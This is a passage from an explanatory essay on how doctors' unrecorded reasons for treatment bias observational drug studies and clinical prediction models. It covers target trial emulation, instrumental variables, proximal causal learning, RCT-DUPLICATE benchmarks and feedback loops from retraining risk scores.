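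The data can't show how far off it is. To test the condition directly, an analyst would have to know how long the treated men would have lived without zidovudine and compare that with the survival of similar men who went untreated. The log records only how long each man lived under the treatment he actually had. An analyst can check that the weights average about one, that the recorded facts balance after weighting, and that every type of patient has some chance of each treatment. The data could pass all these checks in both of the imaginary hospitals described earlier, whose logs were identical although the drug saved lives in one and caused deaths in the other.

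Studies of a single decision need the same assumption, as Hernán and colleagues point out, so weighting requires no new kind of assumption. But when decisions are repeated, there are more points at which an unrecorded reason can affect treatment. A researcher who doubts the assumption can collect more of the doctors' reasons or look for an instrument, which is something that affects the choice of treatment but is otherwise unrelated to the patient's prognosis.

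## Designs for reasons nobody wrote down, 2000 to 2026

Hormone replacement therapy relieves hot flushes and other symptoms of menopause, and by 1992 Americans were getting 31.7 million prescriptions for it a year. Many doctors believed it also protected the heart. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, a review of disputed drug studies, cites a 1998 pooled analysis of observational research in which women who took oestrogen and progestin together had 0.66 times the usual risk of coronary heart disease (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.84). The Women's Health Initiative randomized more than 16,000 women to the same combination or a placebo. In 2002 its investigators reported that women assigned to hormones developed coronary heart disease at 1.29 times the rate of women assigned to the placebo (95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio 1.02 to 1.63).

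Part of the disagreement may come from a "healthy user" effect, a hidden difference between patients rather than a doctor's worry about a sick one. Prada-Ramallal, Takkouche and Figueiras (2019) describe this effect in *Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases*. People with good access to care tend to be better educated and to look after their health, and people who keep taking a drug for years tend to be healthier than those who stop. This bias makes a drug look better than it is, whereas confounding by indication usually makes it look worse.

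Timing may explain the rest. Most women in the trial started hormones long after menopause, when their risk of heart disease was already raised, according to the review *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*. Subgroup analyses suggested that the risks may differ for women who start earlier, an idea called the timing hypothesis.

Many cohort studies also included some women who had already been taking hormones for years when they enrolled, so the studies missed women whom the drug had harmed early on. Suppose 1,000 women start a drug and 100 of them have fragile arteries. In the first year the drug raises the fragile women's risk of a heart attack from 10% to 40%, and after that it has no effect. The other 900 have a 1% risk each year with or without it. The drug causes 30 extra heart attacks in the first year. But a researcher who enrols only women who reach the second year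 without a heart attack will find a rate of 1.6% among users and 1.8% among non-users, and may conclude that the drug is protective.

Researchers who later reanalyzed the data attributed much of the disagreement to timing. In 2005 Ross Prentice and colleagues compared the trial with a cohort that the Women's Health Initiative had followed alongside it. After they adjusted for recorded risk factors and time since starting hormones, the two sets of results were similar, although some difference remained for stroke. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalyzed the Nurses' Health Study, one of the cohorts in which hormones had looked protective, by comparing women who were just starting hormones with women who were not. Most of the apparent protection disappeared. They concluded that time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain the remaining differences between the cohort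 and the trial.

Trials and observational studies of hormone therapy continued to give different results after the dispute. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* pooled 26 trials and 47 observational studies from 2000 to 2019. Hormone users in the observational studies still had fewer heart attacks (0.79, 0.75 to 0.84), while women given hormones in the trials had more strokes (1.14, 1.04 to 1.25). The women in the trials were older and had more underlying disease, so healthier women being more likely to use hormones may not fully explain the difference.

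### Comparing new users of two drugs

An active-comparator new-user design deals with both problems in the hormone studies. It compares people who take a drug with people who take a different drug for the same condition, rather than with people who take nothing, and it follows everyone from their first prescription.

Wang and Schneeweiss, in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023), used this design to forecast the result of CAROLINA, a trial of the diabetes drugs linagliptin and glimepiride. The forecast was part of RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that tested how well insurance claims can reproduce trials. They selected patients from American claims who were starting either drug and met the trial's entry criteria. They measured each patient's characteristics before the first prescription, since anything later might be a result of treatment. They matched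 patients on propensity scores built from more than 100 characteristics, and counted cardiovascular events for as long as patients stayed on the drug. Their hazard ratio was 0.91 (0.79 to 1.05), and the trial's turned out to be 0.98 (0.84 to 1.14).

Before matching, the ratio was 0.92, so adjustment hardly changed it. The choice of comparison seems to have left little recorded confounding to remove. There was more to remove for LEADER, a trial of another diabetes drug against a placebo. Nobody is prescribed a placebo in ordinary practice, so the researchers used people starting a drug they did not expect to affect heart disease as the comparison group. The ratio was 0.57 before matching and 0.82 after, compared with 0.87 in the trial.

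The design doesn't show how either drug compares with no treatment. It also fails when doctors choose between the two drugs based on something that predicts the outcome. For example, coxibs are painkillers thought to be gentler on the stomach than older anti-inflammatory drugs, so doctors favour them for patients prone to bleeding. Comparing new users of the two can't remove this difference between the patients, and claims data rarely record the smoking, drinking and obesity that influence the choice.

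### A doctor's habits as an instrument

Brookhart and Schneeweiss (2007), in *Preference-Based Instrumental Variable Methods for the Estimation of Treatment Effects*, re-examined a study of coxibs that they and colleagues had published the year before. The earlier study relied on differences in how much doctors favored coxibs. If patients end up with their doctors more or less by chance, the doctor's preference acts like a weak form of random assignment to treatment. The researchers measured this preference by whether the last patient the same doctor had started on a painkiller got a coxib.

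Their data covered 37,842 older patients who were starting a painkiller. Those whose doctor had last prescribed a coxib were 22.8 percentage points more likely to get one themselves. They were also 0.21 points less likely to go into hospital with bleeding or an ulcer within 60 days. If the extra coxib prescriptions caused that whole difference, each coxib prescription lowered the risk by 0.21 / 0.228, or 0.92 points. That is about one hospital stay avoided for every 100 patients. In symbols, with Z = 1 for patients whose doctor last prescribed a coxib and A = 1 for patients who got one,

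effect = (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[A | Z = 1] − E[A | Z = 0])

The method requires doctors' preferences to change which drugs patients get, and the data show that they do. The data can't confirm its other two assumptions, which are that patients don't end up with coxib-prescribing doctors because of their stomach risk, and that those doctors don't differ in other care that affects bleeding.

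The recorded facts are somewhat reassuring. Coxib users were 9.8 percentage points more likely than users of other painkillers to be 75 or older, but the difference between the patients of the two groups of doctors was only 1.2 points. Recent use of warfarin, which makes bleeding more likely, differed by 1.8 points between these two groups of patients. But specialists may see sicker patients and also prescribe more coxibs.

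Such small differences matter because the formula divides them by 0.228, which makes them more than four times as large. For example, if an unrecorded habit added five points to the risk of bleeding and were one point more common among patients of coxib-prescribing doctors, it would shift the estimate by 0.22 points, about a quarter of the apparent effect. If preference had changed prescribing by only five points, the same habit would shift the estimate by a full point, more than the apparent effect.

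Brookhart and Schneeweiss derive a test from this. The instrument is less biased than an ordinary comparison only if the hidden factor's imbalance between groups of doctors is less than 22.8% of its imbalance between drugs. Recorded factors can stand in for the hidden one. Age (12%) and a history of bleeding (10%) were below the threshold, but warfarin use (27%) and steroid use (32%) were above it.

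The result also applies mainly to patients whose treatment depends on which doctor they see. If nearly every doctor gives coxibs to patients with a history of ulcers, those patients contribute little to the estimate. Brookhart and Schneeweiss describe how metformin, a diabetes drug, could appear to prevent a dangerous build-up of acid that it can cause in people with poor kidney function. Doctors who rarely prescribe metformin may be more likely to give it to these people by mistake, so patients of frequent prescribers would have fewer of these emergencies.

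Instruments have sometimes given results in line with trials. An analysis of heart attack patients, with regional rates of cardiac catheterization as the instrument, estimated that invasive care lowered mortality by 16%, compared with 8% to 21% in trials. *Physicians' prescribing preferences were a potential instrument for patients' actual prescriptions* reports that, in British records of antidepressant prescribing, doctors' earlier prescriptions had weaker links to possible confounders than patients' actual prescriptions did. Using several earlier prescriptions instead of one made the estimates more precise.

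### Effects that should not exist

A researcher can also look for signs of a hidden reason by using a negative control outcome, which the drug can't influence but which should have the same hidden causes as the outcome of interest. If the drug appears to affect the negative control outcome, the main comparison is probably biased too.

Wang and Schneeweiss used pneumonia in this way when they emulated TRITON-TIMI 38, a trial of prasugrel and clopidogrel, which both prevent blood clots. Neither drug should affect pneumonia, yet patients who started prasugrel were hospitalized with it at 0.83 times the rate of those who started clopidogrel (0.73 to 0.95), perhaps because doctors gave prasugrel to fitter patients. Prasugrel nevertheless looked slightly less effective at preventing heart attacks and strokes than it had in the trial, with a hazard ratio of 0.88 instead of 0.81, although one would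 expect a difference in fitness to make it look more effective.

The project's other controls were no better as a guide to which results to trust. The researchers checked 35 control outcomes, including some with a known benefit or harm, and 83% came out as expected. Five of the six that did not were from emulations that agreed well with their trials. For IMPACT, a trial of inhalers for chronic lung disease, the pneumonia control showed no sign of a problem (1.09, 0.90 to 1.32), but the emulation's main result was 1.13, compared with 0.85 in the trial. Negative controls can reveal confounding only if the hidden reason affects them too, and they can't reveal that two studies addressed different questions.

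### Correcting with two proxies

Researchers can sometimes use variables like these to correct a bias as well as detect it. A 2022 webinar from the Sentinel Initiative, the American drug regulator's safety-monitoring programme, introduces a method called proximal causal learning. It is used when the treatment and the outcome share a hidden cause, such as how readily people seek care, and the record contains two imperfect signs of that cause, called proxies. The first proxy, Z, may influence the treatment but must not affect the outcome directly. The second, W, may influence the outcome but must have no direct link to the treatment or to Z.

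The earlier example of 1,000 patients with identical charts shows how this can work. Suppose somebody now adds two facts to the file. One is whether a relative came with the patient, which is true of 70% of severe patients and 40% of mild ones. The other comes from a form that the doctor never reads, on which 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones report that they can't climb stairs. The analyst doesn't know these percentages, because severity is still missing, but can calculate the following:

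| | Cannot climb stairs | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, came with a relative | 72.5% | 27.0% |
| Treated, came alone | 60.0% | 22.0% |
| Untreated, came with a relative | 38.3% | 17.7% |
| Untreated, came alone | 26.7% | 11.6% |
| All patients | 50.0% | 19.8% |

Bringing a relative does not itself affect survival. Treated patients who brought one died more often only because more of them were severely ill, and the stairs column measures how many more. Compared with treated patients who came alone, the share who had trouble with stairs was 12.5 points higher and the death rate was 5 points higher, or 0.4 points for each point. Half of all patients had trouble with stairs, which is 10 points less than among treated patients who came alone, whose death rate was 22%. So if everyone were treated, the death rate would be 22 − (0.4 × 10), or 18%. The same calculation for untreated patients gives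 a death rate of 24% if nobody were treated. Both figures are correct, although nobody recorded severity.

The general method looks for a function h, called a bridge function, that satisfies

E[Y | A = a, Z] = E[h(W, a) | A = a, Z]

for every value of Z. The average outcome if everybody received treatment a is then E[h(W, a)]. For treated patients in the example, h is 0.38 for those who can't climb stairs and −0.02 for those who can. A death rate can't be negative, so these numbers have a meaning only as parts of an average.

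This correction depends heavily on the choice of proxies. If patients with a relative at the bedside also get help faster, the answer will be wrong. The proxies must also be detailed enough to reflect the hidden reason, and two yes-or-no proxies are enough only if that reason has two levels. Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues tried the method on the catheter data of Connors and colleagues, with blood measurements as proxies. The catheter looked more harmful than it did after ordinary adjustment, so the new estimate was further from the result of the later trials.

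### Writing down the trial first

A good instrument or pair of proxies doesn't correct the bias from starting follow-up at the wrong time. In target trial emulation, researchers first write the protocol of the randomized trial they would have liked to run, specifying who can enter, which treatments to compare, when follow-up starts, what counts as an outcome and which effect to estimate. They then match each item as closely as the records allow.

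Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, cite a Swedish registry study that emulated IDEAL, a trial of early versus late dialysis for failing kidneys. The emulation's hazard ratio for death was 0.96 to 0.97, consistent with the trial, but traditional analyses reversed the association. An analysis can go wrong by following each patient from their first dialysis session. Patients who were going to start late but died while waiting are then left out, so late dialysis looks safer than it is. An emulation avoids this by starting follow-up for everyone at a similar stage of kidney disease, before either group begins dialysis.

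Mistakes of this kind are common. One is immortal time bias, in which a study's design guarantees that some patients survive for part of the follow-up. Wang and colleagues cite a review that found it in 57% of observational studies. But a protocol does not add the doctor's reasons to the record. Researchers still have to adjust for recorded facts in place of randomization, so a target trial emulation can have perfect timing and as much confounding by indication as before.

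### How often the designs match trials

RCT-DUPLICATE is the most systematic attempt to test how well these designs work. Wang and Schneeweiss emulated 32 drug trials in three American claims databases, registering each protocol before they looked at the outcomes. Thirty of the trials had finished and two were still running.

They used three yes-or-no measures of agreement. The first asks whether the trial and the database study lead to the same conclusion about statistical significance, with partial credit for some trials that only set out to show that a drug was no worse than another. The second asks whether the database estimate falls inside the trial's 95% interval. The third divides the difference between the estimates by its standard error,

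z = (θ_trial − θ_database) / √(σ²_trial + σ²_database)

and counts the pair as agreeing if z is between −1.96 and 1.96. Here θ is usually the logarithm of the hazard ratio and σ² is its variance.

| | All 32 pairs | 16 close emulations | 16 looser emulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between estimates | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Agreement on significance, full or partial | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Database estimate inside the trial's interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
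| Difference small enough to be chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

An emulation counted as close if the records had good equivalents for the trial's comparison drug and outcome, and if the trial had no features that are hard to reproduce from claims. Starting treatment in hospital is one such feature, because claims don't record the drugs given there. The researchers wrote this definition after seeing the results, so the gap between the columns may be too large. The overall correlation is also unstable, since removing one or two unusual pairs gave values from 0.44 to 0.86.

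In some of the looser pairs, the trial and the database study addressed different questions. Some patients in IMPACT had to stop their usual inhalers when they entered the trial, which doctors don't normally ask of patients and which can itself cause flare-ups. Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials and Their Non-Randomized Emulations*, tested whether such differences could explain the disagreements in results. Their measure of variation equals 1 when chance alone accounts for the disagreements. It was 1.90 across 29 pairs, and fell to 1.003 once they allowed for treatment that started in hospital, usual treatments that patients had to stop, and drug effects that took a long time to appear.

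If that result holds generally, it leaves little for hidden reasons to explain. But Heyard and colleagues chose those three features by comparing 1,024 models on only 29 pairs, and they call the analysis exploratory. The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues covered 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies, and its best model of this kind explained only about 10% of the variation in agreement.

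That review also found weaker agreement overall, with a correlation of 0.58, or 0.83 for the 62 close emulations. On average the emulations were barely biased, with estimates 0.97 times those of the trials (0.92 to 1.03), but errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The ratio was 0.76 for blood clots in the veins and 1.20 for respiratory outcomes.

Cancer treatment has been a harder test. *Evaluation of the Use of Cancer Registry Data for Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Kumar, Guss and colleagues, 2020) compared 141 trials with matching patients in a large American cancer registry. The correlation between trial and registry hazard ratios was 0.17 before adjustment and 0.25 with propensity scores. In 92 of the trials, survival did not differ significantly between treatments, but the adjusted registry analysis found a significant difference for 59 of them.

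The registry had no laboratory results and no performance status, a rating of how well a patient copes with daily life. Oncologists use both to decide who can tolerate a harsh treatment, so hidden severity is an obvious possible explanation for the low correlation. Another is that the analyses counted survival from diagnosis instead of from treatment, which can create immortal time. The registry also didn't record which chemotherapy drugs patients received. Many of the trials were small, with a median of 396 patients, and random error in their results would lower the correlation even if the registry were perfect.

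Newer cancer studies that follow a trial protocol have done somewhat better, but not well. *Target trial emulation in oncology*, a review of current practice, could compare 21 emulations from 13 articles with their trials, and nine agreed on both significance and the size of the effect. Across the 22 articles in the review that compared an emulation with a real trial, researchers reproduced only 228 of 568 entry conditions.

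### Reasons buried in the notes

Facts like performance status are often missing from registries but present in doctors' notes. In 2022, Jiaming Zeng and colleagues at Stanford used language-processing software to search the notes of prostate and lung cancer patients for terms that might reflect confounding. When they adjusted for these terms, the hazard ratios moved closer to those from trials.

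Large language models can go further, because they can read a passage and fill in a table of facts about the person it describes. In 2024, Nikita Dhawan and colleagues did this with online posts about people's experiences of treatment. Their estimates of treatment effects came within three percentage points of the benchmarks, which included results from real clinical trials. But the posts were not medical records, and a handful of comparisons can't show how well the approach would work for hospital decisions that depend on how sick the patient is.

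Extraction can also introduce errors. A doctor's note from after treatment began may describe the drug's effects, and adjusting for those would hide part of the benefit, as with CD4 counts and zidovudine. A model that misreads some notes will produce an imperfect severity score, and simulations by Sjoding and colleagues showed that such a score can badly mislead a large study. Software also cannot extract the impressions that worried Miettinen, because the doctor never put them into words.

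### Whether agreement justifies trust

The argument for relying on these benchmarks is that a method that has passed many tests deserves some trust where no test is possible. Duke-Margolis (2022), a health policy institute, quotes this argument from the RCT-DUPLICATE website: if database studies consistently match published trials and predict the results of ongoing ones, "we gain confidence in the validity of future real-world data analyses". Wang and colleagues take a similar view in their 2026 review, arguing that disagreements come mainly from mismatches between the emulation and the trial, not from an inherent weakness of observational data.

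Forecasts are the most convincing tests, because nobody can adjust an analysis to fit a result that isn't out yet. Both of RCT-DUPLICATE's completed forecasts agreed with the trial on all three measures. CAROLINA was a reasonable test, but PRONOUNCE, a trial of two prostate cancer drugs, was a weak one because almost any plausible forecast would have fallen inside its confidence interval of 0.59 to 2.79. Researchers have since applied the same measures to newer diabetes drugs. *Cardiovascular outcomes of semaglutide and tirzepatide for patients with type 2 diabetes* compares its emulation of the SURPASS-CVOT trial with the trial's results, which came out later.

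Researchers do not test most emulations this way. All the studies in the 2026 review came out after the trials they emulated, and only 17 of the 49 had a publicly registered protocol. Researchers may also be less likely to publish an emulation that fails to match a known trial result.

A more serious objection is that the benchmarks favour questions where confounding is mild. RCT-DUPLICATE included a trial only if the claims data measured the key confounders and matching could balance them. That is sensible for a fair comparison, but it excludes the cases where a hidden reason would bias the estimate most. The adjusted estimate fell inside the trial's interval in 21 pairs. In 13 of those, the unadjusted estimate was already inside it, though one was right on the edge. This is partly because comparing similar drugs removes confounding before any adjustment. Still, those 13 pairs provide little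 evidence of how well adjustment works when doctors strongly prefer to treat sicker patients.

Three of the diabetes trials suggest what happens when a hidden reason remains. CARMELINA, TECOS and SAVOR-TIMI each compared a newer drug with a placebo. In the database versions, the researchers used a much cheaper, older class of drugs in place of the placebo, and they expected some confounding by income and social position, which claims record poorly. The trials found essentially no effect on cardiovascular events, with hazard ratios of 1.02, 0.98 and 1.00. The database estimates were 0.90, 0.89 and 0.81, so the newer drug looked protective every time. CARMELINA and TECOS still count as agreeing on all three measures. A bias of around 10% can therefore pass these tests, and for many drugs that is as large as the effect being studied.

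Trials are also more common where doctors are unsure what to do. If doctors feel strongly that certain patients need a treatment, they may refuse to randomize them, as many did in the Ontario catheter trial. Doctors' unrecorded reasons are likely to matter most in those decisions, for which a benchmark is least likely to exist. Of the 541 articles that Wang and colleagues rejected after reading them in full, 446 had emulated a hypothetical trial, so there was no real one to check them against. The right heart catheter would probably not have qualified for RCT-DUPLICATE, because the doctors whom Harvey and colleagues consulted named an important reason for using it that was missing from the database.

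## Prediction models trained on patients who were already treated, 2015 to 2026

Hospitals often use their records to predict which patients are in danger. A model relates the age, blood pressure and other recorded facts of past patients to whether they died, then assigns a risk to each new patient. But doctors were treating those past patients, so the records contain only the deaths that treatment failed to prevent. A dangerous condition can therefore look safe because its treatment works. This is the opposite of the error in which confounding by indication makes a good treatment look harmful because sick patients get it.

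### Asthma and pneumonia

The standard example, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), comes from a mid-1990s project that tried to predict deaths from pneumonia so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of patients, they had an 86% chance of ranking a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, compared with 77% for logistic regression. A less accurate method produced rules that people could read, and one of them predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other pneumonia patients.

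The rule described the data correctly, even though doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia. Asthmatic patients usually went straight into intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) said in a talk that they also died less often because people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. The 2015 paper gives no figures that would separate the effect of seeking care sooner from that of intensive care.

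Some invented numbers show what could have happened if the model had decided admissions. Suppose 1,000 asthmatic patients arrive with pneumonia. Doctors send 950 to intensive care, and 8% of them die. They send home the 50 who look least ill, and 4% of those die. The overall death rate is 7.8%, compared with about 11% for all pneumonia patients. If all 1,000 went home, 25% would die. A hospital that relied on the 7.8% figure would class these patients as low risk and send them home, and 172 more of them would die.

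With X for the recorded facts and A = 1 for intensive care, the model estimates

E[Y | X] = P(A = 1 | X) · E[Y | A = 1, X] + P(A = 0 | X) · E[Y | A = 0, X]

A model trained on these records predicts the death rate under the mixture of treatments that doctors chose. The admission decision depends on E[Y⁰ | X], the death rate if every patient with the same recorded facts X went home. The two rates can differ even when the chart records the reason for treatment, as it does with asthma. In an agent's log, a dangerous state can likewise look safe because an overseer always steps in.

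Testing the model on other patients from the same records can't reveal the problem, because those patients had the same care. Caruana (2022) points out that the model is highly accurate partly because it learned such patterns. The model would suit a health insurer forecasting outcomes under ordinary care, but it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

The researchers knew several ways to repair the neural network. They could retrain it without asthmatic patients, remove the asthma column, or relabel every asthmatic patient as having died, though that would treat intensive care as equivalent to death. Removing the column might not have been enough, because the record also listed wheezing, which a network could use instead. They rejected the network mainly because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also get aggressive treatment and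 so appear to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the same thing about asthma, but as a single weight that they could see and change.

Later work supported their caution. Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed 14,199 of the pneumonia patients using a model that adds up a separate curve for each recorded fact and for a few pairs of facts, so people can inspect every part. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843), and asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that the last two patterns also resulted from earlier or more aggressive care. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, AAAS's summary of a later talk, Caruana says the 1990s network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too. Nobody noticed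 at the time because the rule-learning method had produced no rule about it.

A readable model helps only when a reader recognizes an error in it, which is easier for asthma than for an unfamiliar combination of blood tests. The reader then has to choose a better number, which may be impossible to estimate from the data. Setting the asthma term to zero gives asthmatic patients the same predicted risk as otherwise similar patients, which is still too low if asthma raises the risk.

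### The timing of laboratory tests

The newer pneumonia model also predicted a lower risk for patients whose doctors had not checked their blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. Doctors seem to skip this test when a patient looks healthy, so a missing result reflects their judgement. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how much information of this kind hospital records contain.

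One study used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals, covering 272 kinds of laboratory test, to predict whether each patient would be alive about three years later. For each kind of test, one model used the patient's age, sex, race and test results. Another replaced the results with the hour and day of the test and the time since the previous test of the same kind. For 174 of the tests, timing, results or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race alone. Timing predicted survival better than results did for 118 of those 174 (68%).

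Among patients whose white blood cell count was normal when tested at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried about the patient. Whether the patient was in hospital or at a clinic explained only part of the difference between hours.

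Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models very simple, with one kind of test at a time and no diagnoses or drugs. Timing might add much less to a model that included those. Some blood measurements also vary naturally over the day. Even so, the study is good evidence that records indirectly store clinicians' impressions, including those nobody wrote down.

These traces improve a forecast because they indicate how sick a patient is, as treatment did in the example of 1,000 patients with identical charts. They don't identify a treatment effect, and moving a blood test from 4 am to 4 pm wouldn't make a patient less sick. Adjusting for the hour might make a comparison of treated and untreated patients less biased, but two patients tested at 4 am can still look very different at the bedside.

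After treatment starts, more frequent testing can be an early sign that the treatment is failing, so adjusting for it may remove part of the treatment's effect, as adjusting for later CD4 counts did with zidovudine. Forecasts that use test timing also depend on a hospital's testing habits. If a hospital started testing every patient at 4 am, the hour of a test would no longer help identify who was sick.

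### A score that fails because it works

Once doctors act on a model's predictions, later records reflect the model's influence as well as the doctors'. Suppose a ward has 1,000 patients a year. The 200 frail patients have a 40% risk of a dangerous complication and the other 800 have a 5% risk, so 120 patients a year have the complication. A model trained on these records predicts both risks correctly. The ward then gives a preventive treatment to every patient whose predicted risk is above 15%, which lowers the frail patients' risk to 10%. Complications fall to 60 a year.

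By the usual measures, the score has become much worse. It predicted 80 complications among the frail patients, and only 20 occurred. Its accuracy at ranking patients falls from 0.77 to 0.57, close to guessing. If the hospital responds by retraining it each year on the previous year's records, this happens:

| Year | Score for frail patients | Preventive treatment | Complications on the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
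| 1 | None yet | No | 120 |
| 2 | 40% | Yes | 60 |
| 3 | 10% | No | 120 |
| 4 | 40% | Yes | 60 |

In the third year, the new score accurately summarizes the second year's records. The ward stops the treatment because of the score, and the complications return. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a population that stops vaccinating against influenza because vaccination has made influenza look rare.

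They also work out what happens over many rounds of retraining. Let h(s) be the risk that results when doctors act on a score of s. Each retraining replaces s with h(s). A higher score leads to more treatment, which lowers the risk, so h slopes downwards and retraining leaves only one score unchanged. If the slope at that score is −1 or steeper, the scores end up alternating between two values unless they start exactly at the unchanged score. If doctors respond gently enough, the scores settle at the unchanged score.

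Retraining can settle on a score that is accurate but leads to poor outcomes. Suppose the ward treats a share of frail patients equal to their score, so that a score of 40% means treating 40% of them. Then h(s) = 0.4 − 0.3s, and repeated retraining brings the score to about 31%. That score matches the actual complication rate, but about 62 frail patients a year have complications, compared with 20 if the ward treated them all.

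Keeping the old records helps for a while. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, cites research in which retraining on the full history was more robust to feedback than updating on recent data alone. If the ward used all its records each time it retrained, it would keep treating frail patients until year 7, when the pooled risk reaches 15% and treatment stops. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) gives a more favourable result for retraining in general, showing that it can recover the factors in outcomes that don't depend on the model, even when the model's own influence is stronger. But its result for arbitrarily strong feedback concerns positive feedback, where predictions push outcomes towards the predicted values, while successful prevention pushes outcomes away from them.

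Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated the problem with about 130,000 admissions to intensive care. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. Specificity is the share of survivors whom the model correctly classes as low risk. Using one model can also distort the data used to train another. A new mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital had already been using a model for kidney injury. Losses in real hospitals would depend on how often doctors followed the predictions and how well their treatments worked.

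Liley and colleagues suggest leaving a random group of patients without a score, so that their outcomes show what happens without the model's influence. But if the ward held out 20 of its 200 frail patients each year, it could expect six extra complications annually, and one year's data would put those patients' risk anywhere from about 19% to 61%. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that updating a model safely requires recent data on care given without it. Such data would not have fixed the asthma problem, though, because doctors were already sending asthmatic patients to intensive care before any model existed.

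### Accurate predictions that do harm

A model can also make treatment worse and look more accurate as a result. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to reduce the use of radiotherapy in patients with terminal cancer. The hospital trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and keeps radiotherapy for patients with the best outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients it was helping.

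Suppose there are 500 patients with slow-growing tumours and 500 with fast-growing ones. With slow tumours, 60% survive six months whether or not they have radiotherapy. With fast tumours, 40% survive with it and 25% without it. The new policy withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast tumours, which causes 75 more deaths within six months. The model's accuracy at ranking patients nevertheless rises from 0.60 to 0.68, because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened.

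Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under fairly ordinary conditions, using a prediction model can harm patients without lowering the model's ranking accuracy. They consider a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one and now treats according to a single yes-or-no feature. In one case, the hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only the group with the better outlook. If the treatment helps both groups, the model's ranking accuracy can't fall, however much harm the change does. If the hospital instead used to treat no one and now treats high-risk patients, a fall in accuracy is a sign that the treatment is working. These results are hard to apply directly because real hospitals have rarely treated everyone or no one.

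Van Amsterdam and colleagues' second result concerns calibration. When a model is well calibrated, about 40% of the patients with a predicted risk of 40% have the outcome. A model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has not improved anyone's treatment, at least in this setting. Its prediction for each group matches the group's outcome rate at both times, so the rate has not changed. Either the group's treatment didn't change or the change made no difference. The researchers note that American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI nevertheless focus mostly on predictive performance.

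Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction more extreme. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. They don't get ECMO, they die, and the retrained model lowers its estimate to 0%. Improvements in ECMO might have saved some of them, but the hospital would never find out. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a similar danger when a high predicted risk of death leads doctors to withdraw life support.

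### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

The usual reply is that a model should predict what would happen under a specified treatment, rather than under whatever treatment doctors choose. For pneumonia, the model would estimate one risk if the patient goes home, E[Y⁰ | X], and another if the patient goes to intensive care, E[Y¹ | X]. Balcarcel and colleagues call this "prediction under intervention". Retraining on the ward's records then need not undo the model's success. A low complication rate among treated patients would count as evidence about treatment, and the estimated risk without treatment could stay at 40%.

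*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes treating the people at highest risk from treating those whom treatment would help most. In the radiotherapy example, a model that predicted risk both with and without radiotherapy would show a benefit of 15 percentage points for fast-growing tumours and none for slow-growing ones, and the hospital would reverse its policy.

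Estimating these risks from records requires the same assumptions as estimating a treatment effect. *Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations* (2025), for example, assumes that treatments are well defined, that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment, and that there are no hidden reasons for treatment choices. *Causal Longitudinal Prior-Fitted Networks for Counterfactual Outcome Prediction* (2026), which introduces a neural network for treatments that change over time, states that the method does not guarantee that such conditions hold.

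In the invented asthma figures, 4% of the 50 asthmatic patients sent home died, compared with 8% of those sent to intensive care. A model that includes treatment would therefore predict a lower risk at home and still recommend sending all asthmatic patients home. Their true risk at home is 25%, and the observed rate is lower because doctors sent home only the patients who looked least ill. Including treatment has replaced the reverse error with ordinary confounding by indication. If doctors had sent every asthmatic patient to intensive care, the model would have no data on asthmatic patients at home, and its prediction for home treatment would be a guess based on other patients.

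Randomized trials would remove the bias from clinicians' unrecorded reasons for choosing a treatment, but Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change patients' care just to collect better data. A more modest option is to predict what would happen if a treatment became somewhat more or less common, rather than if everyone or no one received it. *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* (2025) develops a method for this and applies it to text-message reminders. Studying smaller changes reduces the problem of some patients almost always getting the same treatment, but unrecorded reasons can still bias the result.

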